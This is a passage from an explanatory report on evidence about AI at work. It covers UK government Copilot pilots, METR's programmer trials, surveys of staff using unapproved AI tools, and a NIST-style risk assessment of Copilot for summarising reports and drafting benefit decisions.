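The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looks more closely at one department's 1,000 licence holders. About 70% had volunteered, and the department picked the rest at random. In November 2024, 300 licence holders kept a usable diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Analysts counted time as a loss if people spent it on Copilot output they threw away or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot.

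An official who spends half an hour generating a picture with Copilot saves an hour and a half if she would otherwise have spent two hours drawing it, but loses half an hour if she would not otherwise have made it. Correcting for tasks that officials would not have done without Copilot turned the average saving on images from 1.5 hours into a loss of 0.5 hours, and cut the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

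Multiplying the corrected figures by how often the diarists did each task gives about 25 minutes saved per person per working day, almost the same as the cross-government figure. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both figures depend on users' own guesses, and people who found Copilot useless may not have kept a diary.

### Quality and errors

The cross-government trial did not test the quality of the work. Users reported improvements, but some worried about incorrect information, and policy staff found that Copilot handled nuance and conflicting opinions poorly.

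The Department for Business and Trade ran a small test. Eleven people did assigned tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing which had been produced with Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with / without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with / without | Quality out of 5, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
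| Writing an email | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Each figure is an average for only two or three people, so one weak Excel user could have changed a whole row. Still, the test contradicts the diarists' belief that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, since its users in the test were slower and less accurate. On the slides, Copilot's users finished almost eight minutes sooner but their work was much less accurate, so time alone is a poor measure.

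When the department asked diarists whether Copilot had presented them with false or misleading information as fact, 22% said yes, 43% said no, and the rest were unsure, had not used it or did not answer. The 22% includes only those who noticed an error, and some admitted that they did not check thoroughly when they were not going to share the result.

### Why saved time may not become more work

If all 20,000 staff in the cross-government trial really saved 26 minutes a day, together they saved the working time of about 1,150 full-time officials. The Government Digital Service could not tell how staff spent that time. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, although it had collected little data on it. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the people who had it.

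Both findings can be true. The 26 minutes saved may come in pieces of three or four minutes between meetings, too short for an official to finish another case. Some users spent the time on training or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them but does not add to the department's output. Others did tasks that nobody had needed before. And if a colleague has to correct a quickly made slide, the correction uses up some of the time saved.

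The users may also have misjudged how much time they saved. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) addresses this better than the other two by comparing 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. After adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, its analysts estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day. But the estimate still relies on self-reports, nobody had measured their work before the trial, and licences went to volunteers and people whom colleagues had nominated.

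An employer could get a better answer by assigning licences by lottery and counting finished work, such as letters answered or cases closed, along with the number that came back with mistakes.

### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with sixteen experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, and afterwards they still believed that it had, by about 20%.

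The trial is good evidence that people misjudge their own time savings, but weak evidence about today's tools. METR began a larger trial with newer AI in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include no change. METR reports these results as speedups of −18% and −4%, which is easy to misread, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, wrongly treats the first group's result as essentially unchanged from the first trial.

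METR considers even the new figures unreliable because AI had become too popular to test this way. Many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one never finished a task that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that probably gained most. METR thinks AI tools likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but cannot say by how much.

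Larger studies without random assignment have had similar results. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents the engineers used. Engineers who adopted an agent had about 24% more proposed changes accepted than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that an accepted change is not the same as the value it delivers, and that the agents can cost an organisation millions of dollars a year.

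Some of the burden falls on colleagues. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, which tracks 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were producing more, but time spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. These are growth rates, so they do not show that the losses exceed the gains. An hour of extra review can still be worth it if the change was valuable. But a manager or Debian maintainer who asks only the developers who wrote the changes how much time they saved will miss that hour.

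In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Staff who break the rules

Banning AI at work may not stop employees from using it. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI. Only about two in five said their workplace had a policy on generative AI, so some of those who admitted breaking policy probably meant broader rules, such as those on confidential information.

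Microsoft reported later that year that 71% of British employees had used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. In early 2026 the security company BlackFog put the figure at about half among workers at large British and American firms, most of whom thought using unapproved tools was acceptable if the employer offered no approved one. Both companies sell products meant to solve this problem. "Not approved" also covers tools the employer has never made a rule about, so neither figure shows how many people defy a ban.

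In the Department for Business and Trade's interviews, many people outside the pilot could not recall any guidance on AI. Some Copilot users had not read the security guidance, and others were so unsure of it that they avoided uses that were probably allowed. An employer whose staff do not know the rules needs to explain them before it punishes anyone.

A ban can reduce leaks even if many employees break it. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 600 would use public chatbots if there were no rule. If one in ten of those pasted in something confidential, there would be 60 leaks. After a ban, 200 employees keep using chatbots in secret. They get no training and cannot ask for advice, so one in five leaks something, for a total of 40 leaks. A fifth of the staff are breaking the rule, yet the ban has prevented 20 leaks. It would increase leaks only if more than 30% of the secret users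 leaked something.

Suppose the company also offers an approved tool that keeps its data private, and only 50 people stay with public chatbots. If one in five of them leaks something, there are 10 leaks, and the staff keep most of the benefit of AI. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests how to read the surveys. When staff break a ban because they have no approved tool, the employer should usually provide one and then enforce the ban on other tools, which is roughly what Samsung has ended up doing.

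This remedy works for leaks because an approved tool can prevent them. It does not help an employer that objects to how companies trained the models, because the approved tool was usually trained the same way. Such an employer has to rely on persuasion or enforcement, as Gentoo does.

### The steps of an assessment

The American government's National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is long and does not set out a single checklist, but its main advice for an organisation that wants to use an AI tool comes to six steps:

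1. Describe the task, the people who will do it, the expected benefit and how they could do it without AI.
2. Find out what data the tool will receive and what the supplier may do with it.
3. List who could suffer harm, including people outside the organisation, and estimate how likely and how serious it is.
4. Test the tool under conditions like those of the real work, and decide how people will check its output.
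5. Name the person responsible.
6. Set a date for reviewing the decision, and make sure that someone can stop the tool if it goes wrong.

The organisation then decides whether to go ahead. In its withdrawn charter, the Society of Authors also asked publishers to assess the risks of each use, but gave much less detail on how to do it. The table applies the steps to two uses of Copilot in a government department: summarising a published report for a colleague, and drafting the decision on a claim for disability benefit.

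| Step | Summarising a public report | Drafting a decision on a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Shorten 60 pages to one. Without AI, the official reads and writes it herself | Apply the legal criteria to one person's evidence and give reasons. Without AI, a trained official does this |
| Data | Already public | Medical records, income, home address |
| Possible harm | A colleague gets a wrong figure and can look it up | A disabled person loses money for rent or food and may not know why |
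| Checking | Compare each figure and main claim with the report | Read all the evidence and reach a decision before seeing any draft |
| Responsible person | The official who sends the summary | The official who makes the decision, and the manager who approved the tool |
| Review date | After a year, or when the tool changes | After a small trial, before any wider use |

The department should allow the summary because Copilot did best at summarising in the observed test, the data are public, and the reader can check the source. As with a lawyer's first draft, a missed error would do little harm and a short check is worth the time.

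The benefit decision should not go ahead in this form. The trials provide almost no evidence about it, because the Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to central office staff, not to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres. Lawyers at the Department for Business and Trade found the tool less suitable because every word of a legal text matters. The department would save time, but a claimant would bear any mistake and might have to wait months for an appeal to correct it.

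Human checking is a weaker safeguard here than it seems. An official who first reads a fluent draft refusing the claim may then look for evidence that supports the refusal. If she reads all the evidence and decides before seeing the draft, as the table requires, she avoids this risk, but the draft then saves her only some typing. The British government's AI Playbook of 2025 tells officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, which an official who signs whatever the tool drafts does not have.

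A different use within the same job might still pass the assessment. A department could test a tool like the one in the trial on American default judgments. The tool would find where a medical report mentions walking or cooking, but would not recommend a decision. The department would need to keep the records in a secure system and compare the results with those of officials working without the tool, including how often claimants won their appeals. An official could also use Copilot to put her finished reasons into plainer English, provided she checked that the meaning had not changed.

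### What an assessment usually leaves out

None of the six steps covers whether the developer wronged anyone in making the tool. The framework mentions copyright, but mainly as a legal risk from using other companies' data and software. An organisation can meet that requirement with an indemnity from the supplier, which doesn't help the authors whose work was used.

Assessing one task at a time also makes it easy to overlook how a model was trained. The same model summarises the report and drafts the benefit decision, so any objection to its training applies equally to both and cannot help an official choose between them. It is better to consider training when the organisation chooses a supplier. Samsung picked its three services for their effectiveness, according to Herald Business. One was Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had been found by a judge a year earlier to have broken the law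 by keeping a library of pirated books. Samsung could have asked each supplier what it had trained on and whether it had paid for the material, and given the answers some weight alongside the results of the pilot.

Energy use is easier to include, and the framework recommends assessing it. The Department for Business and Trade was still working out how to estimate Copilot's environmental impact when it published its evaluation, so the evaluation reported the benefits without that impact. Assessing a single task can also miss small effects that add up. One summary written by Copilot will not harm an official's ability to read a long report, but a year of them might. Some staff in the pilot worried that relying on AI would limit their development.

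Approving a use of AI also does not settle whether every employee must take part. Some people in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot were unwilling to use Copilot because of its environmental impact, and they were free not to. If a department made the tool compulsory, it would have to decide whether to excuse such employees, as two American employers excused workers who objected to AI on religious or humanist grounds.
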